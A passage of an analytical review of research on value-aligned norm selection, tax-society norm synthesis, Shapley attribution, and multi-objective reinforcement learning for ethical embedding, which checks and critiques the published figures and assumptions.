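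Even seven norms make 128 possible sets, so ranking every set is impractical for a long list. Serramia and colleagues instead return to numbers, chosen to preserve the ranking. Each norm's weight is 1 more than the total weight of all lower-ranked norms. B, C and D get 1 each and A gets 4, so A outweighs the other three combined, 4 to 3. They prove that a solver using these weights always finds one of the highest-ranked sound sets.

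However, the weights can become very large. With ten ranks of 100 norms each, a norm in the top rank would have a weight of 101⁹, or about 10¹⁸. Ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic is exact for whole numbers only up to about 9 × 10¹⁵, so a solver that uses it could lose the contribution of the lowest ranks to rounding. The 2020 paper gives no solving times that would show how the method performs on long lists.

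A may also not always be the right choice. If A saves travellers two minutes in a queue while B, C and D prevent attacks, many people who rank free movement above safety would still choose the other three. The method cannot represent this, because it records whether a norm promotes a value but not how much. It also leaves out demotion, so it treats a norm that harms the top value the same as one that has no effect on it.

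The number of norms still matters within a rank. If free movement and safety were equally important, B, C and D would win by three to one. Someone who wanted more safety rules could therefore split one rule into three, and the program would count each part separately unless the regulator had recorded that they overlap.

The same approach works for things other than norms. *On the dominant set selection problem and its application to value alignment* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2021) covers any choice of a subset of objects by someone who has preferences only about the objects' features. For example, a librarian with limited shelf space might know that local history matters more than cookery without being able to score each book. In norm selection, the norms are the objects and the values they promote are the features. The thesis *Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramia Amoros,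 2021) extends the method to graded labels, so that a norm can promote or demote a value to different degrees without the regulator having to give numbers.

### The worth of doing or omitting an action

All these methods start from a statement of which values each norm supports. Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, derive this support from judgements about the action that the norm regulates. For each value v and action a, the regulator gives two numbers from -1 to 1. The first, α⁺(a), says how praiseworthy it is to perform the action, and the second, α⁻(a), how praiseworthy it is not to. An action cannot be praiseworthy both to do and to omit, or blameworthy both to do and to omit. The support for v is then

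- (α⁺(a) − α⁻(a)) ÷ 2 for a norm that obliges agents to do a,
- a fraction of this amount, which the regulator chooses, for a norm that permits a, and
- minus this amount for a norm that forbids a.

In one example, agents in a game find rubbish in their way. The values are civility, with a weight of 2, and timeliness, with a weight of 1. For civility, clearing the rubbish is rated 0.8 and leaving it 0, so an obligation to clear it supports civility by 0.4. For timeliness, clearing it is rated -0.5 and leaving it 0.5, so the obligation supports timeliness by -0.5. The obligation's total score is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. An obligation to clear all the rubbish an agent can see scores 0, because it takes more time, and permission to kick rubbish aside scores -1. The three norms exclude one another, so the program picks the first, which has the highest score.

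This method also adds up weighted support, so it has the same problem with A, B, C and D. If every norm fully supports its own value and has no effect on the other, the method chooses B, C and D over A by 3 to 2. But if B, C and D each demote the top value by more than 1/6, their total falls below 2 and the method chooses A. Norms that are incompatible with A may well demote the value that A supports, so the problem could be rarer in practice than the example suggests. Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is utilitarian but do not discuss this case, although three of them wrote the 2020 paper that criticised it.

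They also apply the method to survey answers from Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic in the 2017 European Values Study. The candidate norms permit or prohibit adoption by homosexual couples and justified divorce, and the values are religion and permissiveness. The weight of religion is the share of respondents who say religion is important to them (31% in Sweden, 72% in Albania and 22% in the Czech Republic), and the weight of permissiveness is the remaining share. Permitting adoption scores 0.56 in Sweden, 0.07 in the Czech Republic and -0.62 in Albania. The program recommends permitting both adoption and divorce in Sweden and the Czech Republic, and prohibiting both in Albania.

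The values barely affect the result of this calculation. The judgement of adoption from the standpoint of religion is the average opinion of the respondents who consider religion important, and the judgement from the standpoint of permissiveness is the average opinion of everyone else. Weighting the two averages by the sizes of the groups gives the average opinion of all respondents, so an ordinary opinion poll would have led to the same recommendations. The adoption scores also come from a question about whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, not whether they should be allowed to adopt. The study, which Serramia and colleagues present as an illustration, shows how to feed survey data into the method, but it is weak evidence that the method captures a country's values.

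### Assumed or measured support

Montes and Sierra, in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, stress that norms must be effective at promoting the values people consider most important. The norm selection methods from 2017 to 2020 don't test this. They assume, for example, that a passport check promotes safety, and the solver only derives what follows from that assumption, so the program will still recommend the check even if it does nothing for safety.

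The 2023 paper accepts part of this point. It observes that researchers often use functions for a norm's support without defining them mathematically, and names the definition by Sierra and colleagues as an exception. It derives the support from judgements about actions. This makes the scores more consistent, since a norm that forbids an action necessarily gets the opposite score from one that requires it. It also gives critics something specific to dispute, such as the judgement that leaving rubbish on the ground is neutral for civility.

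But the judgements are still an input, and the formula uses only those judgements and whether the norm obliges, permits or forbids an action. An obligation to clear up rubbish gets the same score whether everyone obeys it or nobody does. The credentials rule in the uHelp app would score well on safety even if it left children waiting alone outside school.

The sum also assumes that each norm contributes the same amount whatever other norms are in force. This is false for the income tax and the equal refund. The refund has no revenue to share without the tax, so no fixed pair of scores can describe what each norm does for equality. Montes and Sierra avoid this problem by simulating the whole norm system and scoring the outcome. But their measurement is only as good as the simulation, and many proposals on a city's website have none. For those proposals, judgements about actions may be the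 best information available.

A program can choose only from the norms on its list, so better judgements or measurements cannot make it choose a missing one. In the rubbish game, a ban on kicking rubbish aside would score 1, more than three times the winner's score, but it was not among the candidates.

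## How can a program design norms that score well on a value?

A program can help write a norm when the right one is missing from a regulator's list. For example, a designer might specify that each wealth group pays some share of its wealth in tax, then let a program search for the shares that best promote a value. This is called norm synthesis, and the main experiment on it is Montes and Sierra's simulated tax society.

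### A society with ten tax evaders

The society has 200 agents, who start with random amounts of wealth between 0 and 100. At every step, the program ranks them by wealth and divides them into five groups of 40. Four norms then apply:

- Collection sets a tax rate for each group, as a share of its members' current wealth.
- Redistribution sets each group's share of the common fund, which consists of the taxes and fines plus 5% growth. The members of a group split their share equally.
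- Detection sets the probability of catching each evader at each step, up to 50%. Ten of the agents are evaders, who never pay voluntarily.
- The fine is what a caught evader pays on top of the tax.

The four norms have twelve parameters, but only eleven can be set freely because the redistribution shares must add up to 100%. Trying only ten settings for each of the eleven would mean testing 100 billion norm systems.

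The two values are equality and fairness. The score for equality is 1 − 2 × G, where G is the Gini index,

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs of agents) ÷ (2 × n² × average wealth),

for n agents with wealth x₁ to xₙ. The score for fairness is

2 × (share of evaders in the poorest group) − 1,

which is 1 if all ten evaders end up in the poorest group. Montes and Sierra estimate each degree of alignment from the final states of 500 simulated paths of ten steps. For both values together, they multiply the two scores of each final state, and make the product negative if both scores are negative.

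The fairness score ignores everyone who pays their taxes in full. The poorest group has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 of its members have paid in full. The score doesn't fall no matter how badly a norm system treats them.

### Breeding tax systems

Montes and Sierra search for well-aligned norm systems with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 100 random systems. To choose a parent, it draws two systems at random and keeps the one with the higher degree of alignment, which is its score. Two parents produce a child whose parameters lie between theirs or slightly beyond. In each generation, the five best old systems replace the five worst children, so the best score never falls. The search ends when a system scores above 0.9, when 50 generations bring no improvement, or after 500 generations. Running all 500 could require up to 25 million simulated paths. The algorithm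 needs only the scores, not a formula for how they depend on each tax rate.

The table shows the best norm system from each search, with the groups ordered from poorest to richest.

| Value | Tax rates (%) | Shares of the fund (%) | Detection | Fine | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44% | 61% | 0.95 |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45% | 56% | 0.93 |
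| Both combined | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31% | 77% | 0.66 |

The search stops once a system passes 0.9, so the first two scores are high but not proven maxima. Another run could well find quite different tax rates that score equally well, so the exact figures don't mean much.

The system for equality takes a similar share from everyone and gives a similar amount back. In the first step, an honest agent with 90 pays 24.3 and receives about 10, while an agent with 10 pays 2 and receives about 15. But an evader with 90 who escapes detection keeps all of it and still receives the refund. In the run that Montes and Sierra plot, most of the evaders become the richest agents. The equality score hardly reflects this because there are so few evaders. If 190 agents had 50 each and all ten evaders had 75, the score would still be 0.95.

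The system for fairness puts about 96% of the evaders in the poorest group, even though its detection rate and fine are no harsher than those of the system for equality. Montes and Sierra explain that the system takes a lot from the two richest groups, where undetected evaders end up, and gives most to the middle groups, which contain few evaders. With a detection rate of 45%, an evader has a 99.7% chance of being caught at least once in ten steps, and an agent who falls into the poorest group has almost no way out because that group receives only 2% of the fund. The 30 or more honest agents in the group are stuck there too, and most honest agents end up in the lower half of the wealth range.

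These results depend on agents who never change their behaviour. A fine of 77% deters no evaders, although deterrence is usually a main reason to have fines. A tax of 79% of a group's wealth at every step doesn't make anyone hide money or work less. High taxes make the society richer, because the common fund grows by 5% and private wealth doesn't grow. Montes and Sierra say they don't intend the model as a reliable picture of tax policy, and they expect the best norms to change with how agents make decisions.

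### Which norm deserves the credit?

A designer who gets such a system from a program may want to know which of its norms matter. Montes and Sierra answer this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Despite the name, it is not a value in the sense of equality or fairness. Here the team is the norm system N, and the earnings are its degree of alignment with a value v. The Shapley value of norm i is

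φᵢ(v) = sum over all sets S of other norms in N of [|S|! × (|N| − |S| − 1)! ÷ |N|!] × [Algn(S with i, v) − Algn(S, v)],

where |S| is the number of norms in S. The formula is easier to understand as an average. Suppose we introduce the four norms one at a time and record how much each changes the degree of alignment when it arrives. The Shapley value is a norm's average contribution over all 24 possible orders.

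For example, detection and the fine depend on each other, because nobody pays a fine without being caught. If the two together raised fairness by 0.8 and neither did anything alone, whichever was added second would be credited with the full 0.8. Each is added second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.4.

Every step needs some tax rate and some way to divide the fund, so Montes and Sierra remove a norm by replacing its parameters with those of a baseline system that leaves everyone's wealth unchanged. In the baseline, the tax rates, the detection rate and the fine are all 0, and each group's share of the fund is 20%. The norms' Shapley values add up to the difference between the norm system's degree of alignment and the baseline's.

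| Norm | Equality | Fairness | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Sum | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.83 |

The first two sums match the differences from the baseline, but the third should be 0.88 according to the paper's appendix, and rounding cannot explain the gap. The table may be right and the appendix wrong. Multiplying the average scores for equality and fairness gives a combined degree of about 0.62 for the norm system and -0.20 for the baseline, instead of the published 0.66 and -0.22, which makes the difference 0.83.

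Giving every agent an equal refund lowers the Gini index, because the index measures inequality relative to average wealth. The equality column nevertheless suggests that inequality falls almost entirely because of tax collection. Montes and Sierra concluded in 2021 that the index falls mainly when agents pay their taxes, before they get anything back, and that an equal refund only shifts everyone's wealth upwards.

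We can check this with the average starting wealth of the five groups, which is about 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If we ignore the evaders and the differences within groups, the Gini index starts at 0.320. Under the system for equality, it falls to 0.315 after the first collection and to 0.208 after the refund, so most of the drop comes from the refund. Redistribution has such a low Shapley value because removing it puts an equal refund in its place, which would have lowered the index to 0.220 anyway. The Shapley value therefore measures only the benefit of departing from equal shares.

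A Shapley value of 0 can also be misleading. Collection has a value of 0.00 in the combined case, but adding it could raise alignment in some orders and lower it in others. Montes and Sierra can rule this out only if a norm system is monotone, meaning that adding one of its norms to any combination of the others never lowers the degree of alignment. They checked every combination and found that only the system for equality is monotone. A designer who abolished the taxes in the combined system because of the 0.00 might therefore lower its alignment.

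### How well do two values get along?

The second tool measures how a norm system designed for one value performs on another. Montes and Sierra call a set of values compatible to degree d under a norm system if the system's degree of alignment with each value is at least d. The highest such d is the system's lowest alignment score across those values. They also searched for the norm system that maximizes this lowest score.

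| Norm system designed for | Equality | Fairness | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | -0.28 | -0.26 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Both combined | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| The lower of the two scores | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| No change (baseline) | 0.34 | -0.59 | -0.22 |

By Montes and Sierra's measure, the system designed for equality makes the society fairer, though much less than one designed for fairness. About 36% of the evaders end up in the poorest group under the system for equality, compared with about 20% at the start. Its fairness score of -0.28 is bad on their scale but better than the baseline's -0.59. In their 2021 paper, they inferred that pursuing fairness helps equality but pursuing equality harms fairness, and the second claim does not follow from these figures.

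The compromise in the fourth row scores 0.74 on both values. Montes and Sierra concede that this is not much better than the combined system, whose lower score is 0.71. The combined system also scores far higher on fairness, even though it has a lower detection rate and a fine of 77%, compared with the compromise's 85%, the largest of all. In the plotted run, the compromise splits the society into two classes, one with less than 50 and one with more, and all the evaders are in the poorer class, so a society can score 0.74 for equality even if many people would not call it equal.

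Compatibility also compares averages over many runs, which may hide conflicts within each run. Suppose a norm system produced a society that was perfectly equal but neutral on fairness in half the runs, and one that was perfectly fair but neutral on equality in the other half. Both values would average 0.5, even though no single society would score well on both.

### A menu instead of a winner

All of these searches return one norm system, so the designer must decide how to combine the values before seeing what is possible. In *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) keep the values separate. Their program returns a set of norm systems that are Pareto optimal among those it has tried, so switching from one to another to gain on one value means losing on another. The designer can compare these trade-offs before choosing a system.

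The tax society is the same, but its members have different values. The government wants equality. The richest group wants the largest possible share of all wealth, the second-richest wants to gain as much as possible from the common fund, the middle group wants fairness, and the poorest wants a low tax rate for itself. The second-poorest group has no assigned value. The table shows the system that does best on each value.

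| Best for | Equality score | Richest group's share of wealth | Poorest group's tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government (equality) | 1.00 | 20% | 1% |
| Middle group (fairness) | 0.76 | 32% | 0.1% |
| Richest group (own wealth) | -0.60 | 99.9% | 98% |
| Second-richest group (own gain) | -0.49 | 86% | 0% |
| Poorest group (own tax rate) | -0.23 | 65% | 0% |

The last row shows the danger of grounding a value too narrowly. The poorest group's value is based only on what its members pay, not on what they receive. The group's tax rate of zero therefore satisfies that value fully, even though the richest fifth of the society owns almost two thirds of the wealth.

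The table leaves out the fairness scores because they run as high as 7, although the printed formula cannot exceed 1. Riad and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. We therefore cannot tell how fair a score of 7 is, which makes it hard to assess their claim that a system can be nearly perfect on equality and fairness at once.

They also compared four search algorithms by running each 30 times. One measure of quality was hypervolume, the size of the region between the solutions found and the worst possible point, where larger is better. With two values, NSGA-II had the highest average (0.90), two others were statistically tied with it, and MOMBI2 scored 0.03. With five values, MOEA/DD (0.39) and MOMBI2 (0.38) did best, and NSGA-II came last (0.32). A designer who adds values to a problem may therefore need to change the algorithm.

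When a program produces several solutions, someone still has to choose one. In a later version of the work, Riad and colleagues let the agents vote. Instead of voting according to its values, each agent picks one of the norms' parameters at random, such as the fine or its own group's tax rate, and supports the solution in which that parameter is highest. In the case with five values, the winning solution taxes the poorest group at 71%, the highest rate of all, even though a low tax rate was the only thing that group wanted.

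With two values, the vote selects a system that scores 0.80 on fairness and 0.86 on equality. Riad and colleagues consider this better than Montes and Sierra's 2021 results, which came from optimising one value at a time. It would also beat the compromise that scores 0.74 on both, but the comparison is unreliable. The selected system catches evaders 92% of the time, although the stated limit is 50%, and its redistribution shares add up to 276% instead of 100%. The program may rescale these numbers before using them. If it doesn't, the system scores higher by violating constraints that Montes and Sierra's systems had to satisfy. The comparison also lists the fairness of the system optimised for equality as 0, but Montes and Sierra reported -0.28.

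### From tax rates to written rules

Both programs adjust numbers in norms that a person has already written. They could raise a fine to 85%, but could not propose to exempt first offenders. Finding the content of a norm is harder. In *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021) study how to derive a norm from records of past behaviour labelled good or bad. A designer cannot usefully order cars not to collide, but the records might show that collisions follow high speeds, which suggests a speed limit. The program must find a condition that triggers the norm, a state that the norm then forbids or requires, and a deadline. The norm has to be broken in every bad record and in none of the good ones. Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that finding such a norm is NP-complete, and so is making the smallest repair to an existing one. For some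 sets of records, no norm of this form meets the requirement.

Language models can also generate the content of norms, because they can write and rewrite rules in plain language. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) treats this as an optimisation problem much like Montes and Sierra's, but the search varies a "constitution" instead of tax rates. A constitution is a set of written rules with priorities, and the agents are language models that follow the applicable rule with the highest priority. The search aims for a stable society that makes collective progress and discourages destructive behaviour. Since language models can respond differently to the same rules, a constitution leads to a range of possible histories, as a tax system does.

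*Internal vs. External* (2026) compares two ways to write such a constitution, both starting from an empty one. In the external method, a language model adds, changes and removes rules to maximise a score for the whole society. In the internal method, the agents propose amendments, debate them and vote. The external method can invent an exemption for first offenders, which Montes and Sierra's program cannot. But the designer still has to supply the score, so a narrow definition of fairness would cause the same problem as in the tax society.

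Attempts to apply norm synthesis to real policy have concentrated on poverty. In *A Norm Optimisation Approach to SDGs*, Curto, Montes, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2022) proposed simulating how norms based on equal opportunity or social solidarity affect discrimination against the poor, which the philosopher Adela Cortina named "aporophobia" in 1995. They also proposed simulating how much of this discrimination a policy against poverty can tolerate and still succeed. According to its website, the resulting project, NOA-Poverty, works with non-governmental organisations to guide a new generation of policies.

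The project's models address one of the tax society's main weaknesses, that its agents never decide anything. *An Agent-Based Model for Poverty and Discrimination Policy-Making* (2023) describes agents that act on their needs, and takes Barcelona's poverty policies as its first case study. *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?* (2024) builds on that design. Its agents represent citizens with profiles based on real demographic data, and the legal framework influences what they do each day. This is much closer to a real city than the tax society's 200 agents with random wealth. It also makes the simulation harder to validate because, as the paper notes, there is no empirical evidence yet that aporophobia hinders poverty reduction. The model can show how discrimination might keep people poor, but a city would need outside evidence before using it to choose policies.

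## How can a learning agent be made to respect values while pursuing its own goal?

The evaders in Montes and Sierra's tax society never start paying, however high the fine, because their behaviour is fixed. An agent that learns from experience would adjust to a fine, so a designer can look for penalties and rewards that make respecting a value the agent's best strategy. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) showed how to calculate these penalties and rewards.

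### From one reward to several

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number called a reward, and it searches for the policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) that earns it the most reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.7, for example, a reward one step away counts for 70% as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away counts for 49%.

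A multi-objective Markov decision process has a separate reward for each objective, so each policy has one total reward per objective. The table shows three policies for an agent with its own goal and an ethical objective.

| Policy | Own goal | Ethics | Weighted sum | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | below 1 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 7 + 3w | between 1 and 1.5 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 4 + 5w | above 1.5 |

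All three are Pareto optimal, since switching from one to another always worsens one objective. Ordinary learning algorithms need a single reward, so the designer multiplies the ethical reward by a weight w and adds it to the agent's own. The agent is certain to prefer C only if w exceeds 1.5. At exactly 1.5, B and C tie at 11.5 and the agent could learn either.

The policies that are best for some weight form the convex hull. A Pareto-optimal policy can lie outside it. For example, if B were worth (6, 3), neither A nor C would beat it on both objectives, but no weight would make it the best.

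The degree of alignment also fits this framework. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use each value's preference function as a separate reward. They score protocols, such as those of a fire department, which recommend each action in each state to a degree between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (obligatory). A protocol's alignment with a value is the average, over the paths that an agent following it would take, of

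(1 − γ) × (p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂ + …),

where p₀, p₁ and so on are the preferences for successive transitions, and γ is the discount factor. Unlike the original definition, this formula takes account of how likely each path is and works for paths that never end. It also gives more credit for an early improvement than for the same improvement later. A program can then compute the Pareto-optimal protocols and leave the choice to the organisation.

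### Penalties and praise

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar want ethics to come before the agent's own goal. They divide the ethical reward into a normative part, which penalises breaking norms, and an evaluative part, which rewards praiseworthy acts. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) defines a moral value as a set of norms and a function that rates actions from -1 to 1, and derives both parts of the reward from this definition. The agent gets -1 for each norm it breaks. An action with a positive rating earns that rating, and one that is blameworthy but permitted earns 0. The evaluative part is needed because a list of duties leaves out good acts that go beyond duty, such as charity, which philosophers call supererogatory.

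An ethical policy breaks no norms and collects as much praise as any policy can. Of the ethical policies, the ethical-optimal one does best on the agent's own goal. The designer's task, called ethical embedding, is to find a weight w such that every policy that maximises

R₀ + w × (R_N + R_E)

is ethical-optimal, where R₀ is the agent's own reward, R_N the penalties and R_E the praise.

Such a weight always exists if the numbers of states and actions are finite and at least one ethical policy exists. Every unethical policy has a lower ethical total than an ethical one, so a large enough weight makes it worse. Because there are finitely many deterministic policies, the designer can use the largest weight that any unethical one requires.

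The algorithm in the 2022 paper first computes the convex hull. It then finds the policies with the highest and second-highest ethical totals, and calculates the weight at which the first overtakes the second. In the table above, these are C and B, and the weight is 1.5. C overtakes A at a lower weight, 1.2, so A doesn't affect the result. The designer adds a small margin to avoid a tie. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains that the designer chooses the smallest sufficient weight in order to interfere as little as possible with the agent's learning.

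### Rubbish on the way to work

Both papers test the method on a small grid where two agents walk to their destinations. Rubbish blocks the agent on the left, which can throw it aside, possibly hitting the other agent, or take it to a bin. In the 2021 version, the learning agent gets 20 for arriving and -1 for every other step. Hitting the other agent costs 10 ethical points, and using the bin earns 10. The convex hull contains three policies, with these discounted totals:

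| Policy | Own goal | Penalties | Praise | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish regardless | 4.67 | -10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Avoid hitting anyone, but ignore the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Take the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The agent learned to use the bin with a weight of 0.71 and a standard algorithm called Q-learning. In the 2022 version, the ethical rewards are a tenth as large, so the weight must exceed 7. The weight therefore does not by itself measure how important civility is. In both versions, a trip to the bin must be worth more than 7 points to the agent after weighting.

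The 2022 paper reports that the agent's totals settled in fewer than 1,500 episodes. However, it describes a run with a weight of 0.71 and an ethical total of 2.4, which match the larger rewards used the year before. A weight of 0.71 would be far too small for the 2022 rewards.

The published totals also show why the threshold is 7. They are consistent with a discount factor of 0.7 and an agent that arrives one step later under each policy in the table than under the policy above it. When the agent would collect its 20 points under the second policy, it receives −1 plus the praise under the third, and collects the 20 points one step later. For a discount factor γ, the praise must therefore exceed 21 − 20γ to make up for the delay. This threshold is 7 if γ is 0.7 but only 3 if γ is 0.9, so a designer who overestimates γ could set the weight too low.

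The designer therefore needs to know the agent's own reward and how heavily it discounts the future. That assumption is reasonable for someone who trains the agent, but much less so for the host of an open platform where the agents belong to strangers.

### When the guarantee applies

The most restrictive condition is that an ethical policy must exist. Suppose a robot can rescue two drowning people only by trespassing, and it receives one point of praise for each rescue and a one-point penalty for the trespass. No policy both obeys the norm and collects all the praise, so no ethical policy exists and the theorem does not apply. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar keep the two parts of the reward separate so that an agent cannot neglect norms to accumulate praise. But both parts have the same weight in the final sum, so the robot would trespass if the rescues came soon enough.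 That is probably the right decision here, but the same weighting would let an agent offset a cruel act with two kind ones.

The definition of an ethical policy is also very demanding. Supererogatory acts are by definition optional, yet an ethical-optimal agent must earn all the praise it can before its own goal counts. An agent praised for clearing rubbish might never get to work if new rubbish kept appearing. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may seem too restrictive, but defend it as necessary for the theoretical guarantee. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions a less demanding option, which is to require a minimum score on each ethical objective.

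Finally, the theorem applies to the policies that are optimal once learning is complete. An agent that is still learning can hit others with rubbish many times, which is harmless in a simulation but not on a street.

### Several values and several agents

Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, extend the method to a ranking of values. They treat the agent's own goal as Schwartz's value of "achievement" and require that it never rank first. The best policy has the highest total for the top value, and lower values only break ties. In a finite world, some set of weights always reproduces this ranking, and a linear programme can find one.

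One example is a simulated car that must rank safety above comfort and comfort above achievement. It gets 14 for reaching its destination, -1 for every other step, -10 in safety for hitting a pedestrian and -10 in comfort for driving over a bump. A policy aimed only at arriving scores 10 for achievement, -20 for comfort and -7.5 for safety. The ethical policy scores 6 for achievement and 0 for both comfort and safety. The program returned weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, and a car trained with them learned the ethical policy.

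Safety ranks first but, oddly, has the smallest weight. The linear programme minimises the ethical policy's weighted total, which is meant to keep the weights small. But the policy scores 0 on both comfort and safety, so its total is 6 whatever their weights are, and minimising it does not distinguish between sufficient sets of weights. With the weights the programme returned, hitting a pedestrian loses 5.5 points and driving over a bump loses 7.5. On a different street, where the car could avoid a bump only by hitting a pedestrian, it would lose fewer points by hitting the pedestrian. The guarantee therefore holds only for the environment the designer used to calculate the weights.

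Recalculating them can take hours. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues timed the algorithm on artificial grids with two to nine objectives. With seven positions along each dimension, it took about 6 seconds for four objectives, 49 seconds for five, 12 minutes for six and almost five hours for seven. Of the 64 combinations of grid size and number of objectives, 13 took more than ten hours. Nearly all the time goes into computing the convex hull, which does not depend on the ranking, so a designer who only reorders the values can reuse it.

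The journal version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026), again uses a simulated car and an artificial environment. Its title replaces "guaranteeing" with "provably incentivising". The new wording is more accurate because the designer can make the ethical policy the best one but cannot ensure that every agent finds it.

With several learning agents, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, therefore look for a weight that makes ethical behaviour an equilibrium, and illustrate the method with an apple-gathering game. More recent work replaces the exact calculation with an approximate one, using a gathering game where agents must help one another for the whole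 population to survive. This makes larger problems feasible but weakens the guarantee.

Multi-objective learning is also used for more realistic tasks. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes a driving system that lets a user's preferences change the weights on its objectives while the car is running. But these objectives are aspects of driving style, such as comfort and speed, and adapting to a passenger's taste is a different problem from ensuring that safety always comes first.

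### Keeping the objectives apart

Peter Vamplew, Richard Dazeley and colleagues argued in 2018 that aligning AI with people is a multi-objective problem, and warned that when rewards are combined in a weighted sum, their relative scale strongly influences what an agent learns. Ethical embedding addresses this by calculating the weight instead of guessing it. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that a single reward may be inadequate when several values or stakeholders conflict. *Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) proposes using multi-objective learning to adjust an agent's behaviour as preferences change. Such an agent can serve people who disagree, whereas ethical embedding fixes one ranking before learning starts.

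Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, tried to avoid writing an ethical reward. They used a language model that Frazier and others had trained in earlier work on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well. The model classifies sentences describing actions as normative or not. Its accuracy was up to 90% on the comic and 83% and 85% on two other collections of text. Al Nahian and colleagues call it a normative prior because it gives the agent a general idea of acceptable behaviour before the agent starts a particular task.

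Al Nahian and colleagues tested the classifier in three small text-based games. In one, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery, and beating up an informant and shooting the robber takes fewer steps than doing the informant a favour and persuading the robber to surrender. An agent rewarded only for completing the task will probably learn the violent solution. Adding the classifier's score to the reward brings back the problem of choosing a weight, because the agent still shoots the robber if the weight is too small and may not finish the task if it is too large. The researchers had more success with policy shaping, in which the agent learns from the task reward but the classifier re-ranks its possible actions at every step. They report that the resulting agents were effective and that people saw their behaviour as more normative.

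Unlike ethical embedding, this approach offers no guarantee, and because the classifier is wrong 15% of the time, it will sometimes approve the wrong action. Its judgements also depend on how someone words the action and on what the comic's creators considered good manners. Its advantage is that nobody had to write norms for specific situations, such as dealing with bank robbers.

### Who writes the ethical reward?

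One objection to ethical embedding is that it assumes the hardest part, capturing the value in a reward, is already done. The 2021 paper takes the ethical reward as given. The 2022 paper proves that an agent which maximises its ethical reward will obey the norms and act as praiseworthily as possible, provided that an ethical policy exists. But this only shows that the reward matches the norms and ratings the designer wrote down. If uHelp's designer rewarded only credential checks, the agent would make them even when the checks left children waiting outside school. The embedding could make the mistake worse, because it gives the ethical reward enough weight to override the agent's other goals.

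The objection is correct, but it applies equally to the scoring functions and ratings that other methods in this field require. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, concludes that researchers should accept that multi-objective and constrained learning can produce much ethical behaviour, and should focus on how to represent ethics in the objectives and constraints.

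One way is to replace the fixed reward with explicit reasoning. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes AJAR, a system by Chaput that uses arguments to judge an agent's actions against moral values. Someone still has to write the arguments, but other people can read and challenge them. Another way is to learn the rewards from people. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) combine demonstrations of different social norms into one Pareto-optimal policy and adjust the weights interactively. They tested this on a delivery task and an emergency task. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues are sceptical of relying only on observation, because people's habits are not always ethical and a learned reward contains no explicit norms for a designer to check.

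## Can a program learn what people value, and how much?

Instead of writing an ethical reward by hand, a designer can try to have a program learn one from people. But any choice a person makes depends on two unknowns: what each value means to that person in that setting (its grounding) and how much the person cares about each value (their value system). Suppose Maya and Tom can each choose between a three-hour direct train and a two-hour trip with one change. Both choose the direct train, and a program tries to explain this by comfort and efficiency.

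| | More comfortable | More efficient | Choice | Value that matters more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Direct train | Connection | Direct train | Comfort |
| Tom | Connection | Direct train | Direct train | Efficiency |

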